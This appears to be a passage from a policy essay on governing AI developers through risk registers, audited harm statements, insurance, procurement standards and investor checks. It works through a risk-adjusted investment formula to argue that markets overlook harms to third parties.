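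Chakravorti's register of AI risks could serve as a model, since it records how severe each harm was, who bore it and whether a remedy exists. Because Anthropic would be writing about itself, an independent auditor would need to check the statement, and somebody would have to decide what happened if it revealed a serious harm. Chakravorti also argues that investors should want the statement because harm to the public may eventually cost them money. That may help persuade them, but harms that will never cost shareholders anything belong in the statement just as much.

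### Governance by buyers, auditors and investors

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) think markets can do much to make firms count public harm. *AI Governance through Markets* discusses four tools: insurance, independent audits, purchasing standards and investors' checks before they invest. The researchers argue that uncertainty about AI's risks already discourages businesses from adopting it, so developers can profit by showing that their products are safe. Markets can also adapt faster than legislation and give companies a reason to comply before anyone inspects them.

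This is persuasive for harms that fall on the buyer. A hospital can refuse a diagnostic tool without an audit, and a bank can demand a record of what an AI agent did to its files. But the formula that Moreira Tomei and colleagues use to value an AI investment shows where the approach stops working:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − λ × variability of return

where λ measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a project has an expected return of $100 million, the return typically varies by $40 million, and λ is 0.5. The project is worth $80 million to the investor. If it also does $1 billion of harm to strangers who can't sue or retaliate, it is still worth $80 million. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the expected return leaves out such harm unless someone explicitly includes it, and they don't claim that markets alone can adequately protect society.

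The example of commercial landlords has the same limitation. When insurers raised premiums for buildings in disaster-prone areas, owners put on new roofs. Those roofs mostly protected the owners' own property, whereas an AI developer's worst accidents would mostly damage property belonging to others.

Markets can still help enforce a standard that somebody else sets. A government could buy AI only from developers whose models had passed an independent test for dangers to the public, and require its contractors to do the same. Developers whose models failed would lose sales even if their products worked perfectly for the customer. The strength of this incentive would depend on how much the government bought and whether it refused to buy useful models that failed. CSIS similarly recommends that governments license independent organizations to verify AI companies' safety practices, which would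 give insurers and buyers reliable assessments to use.
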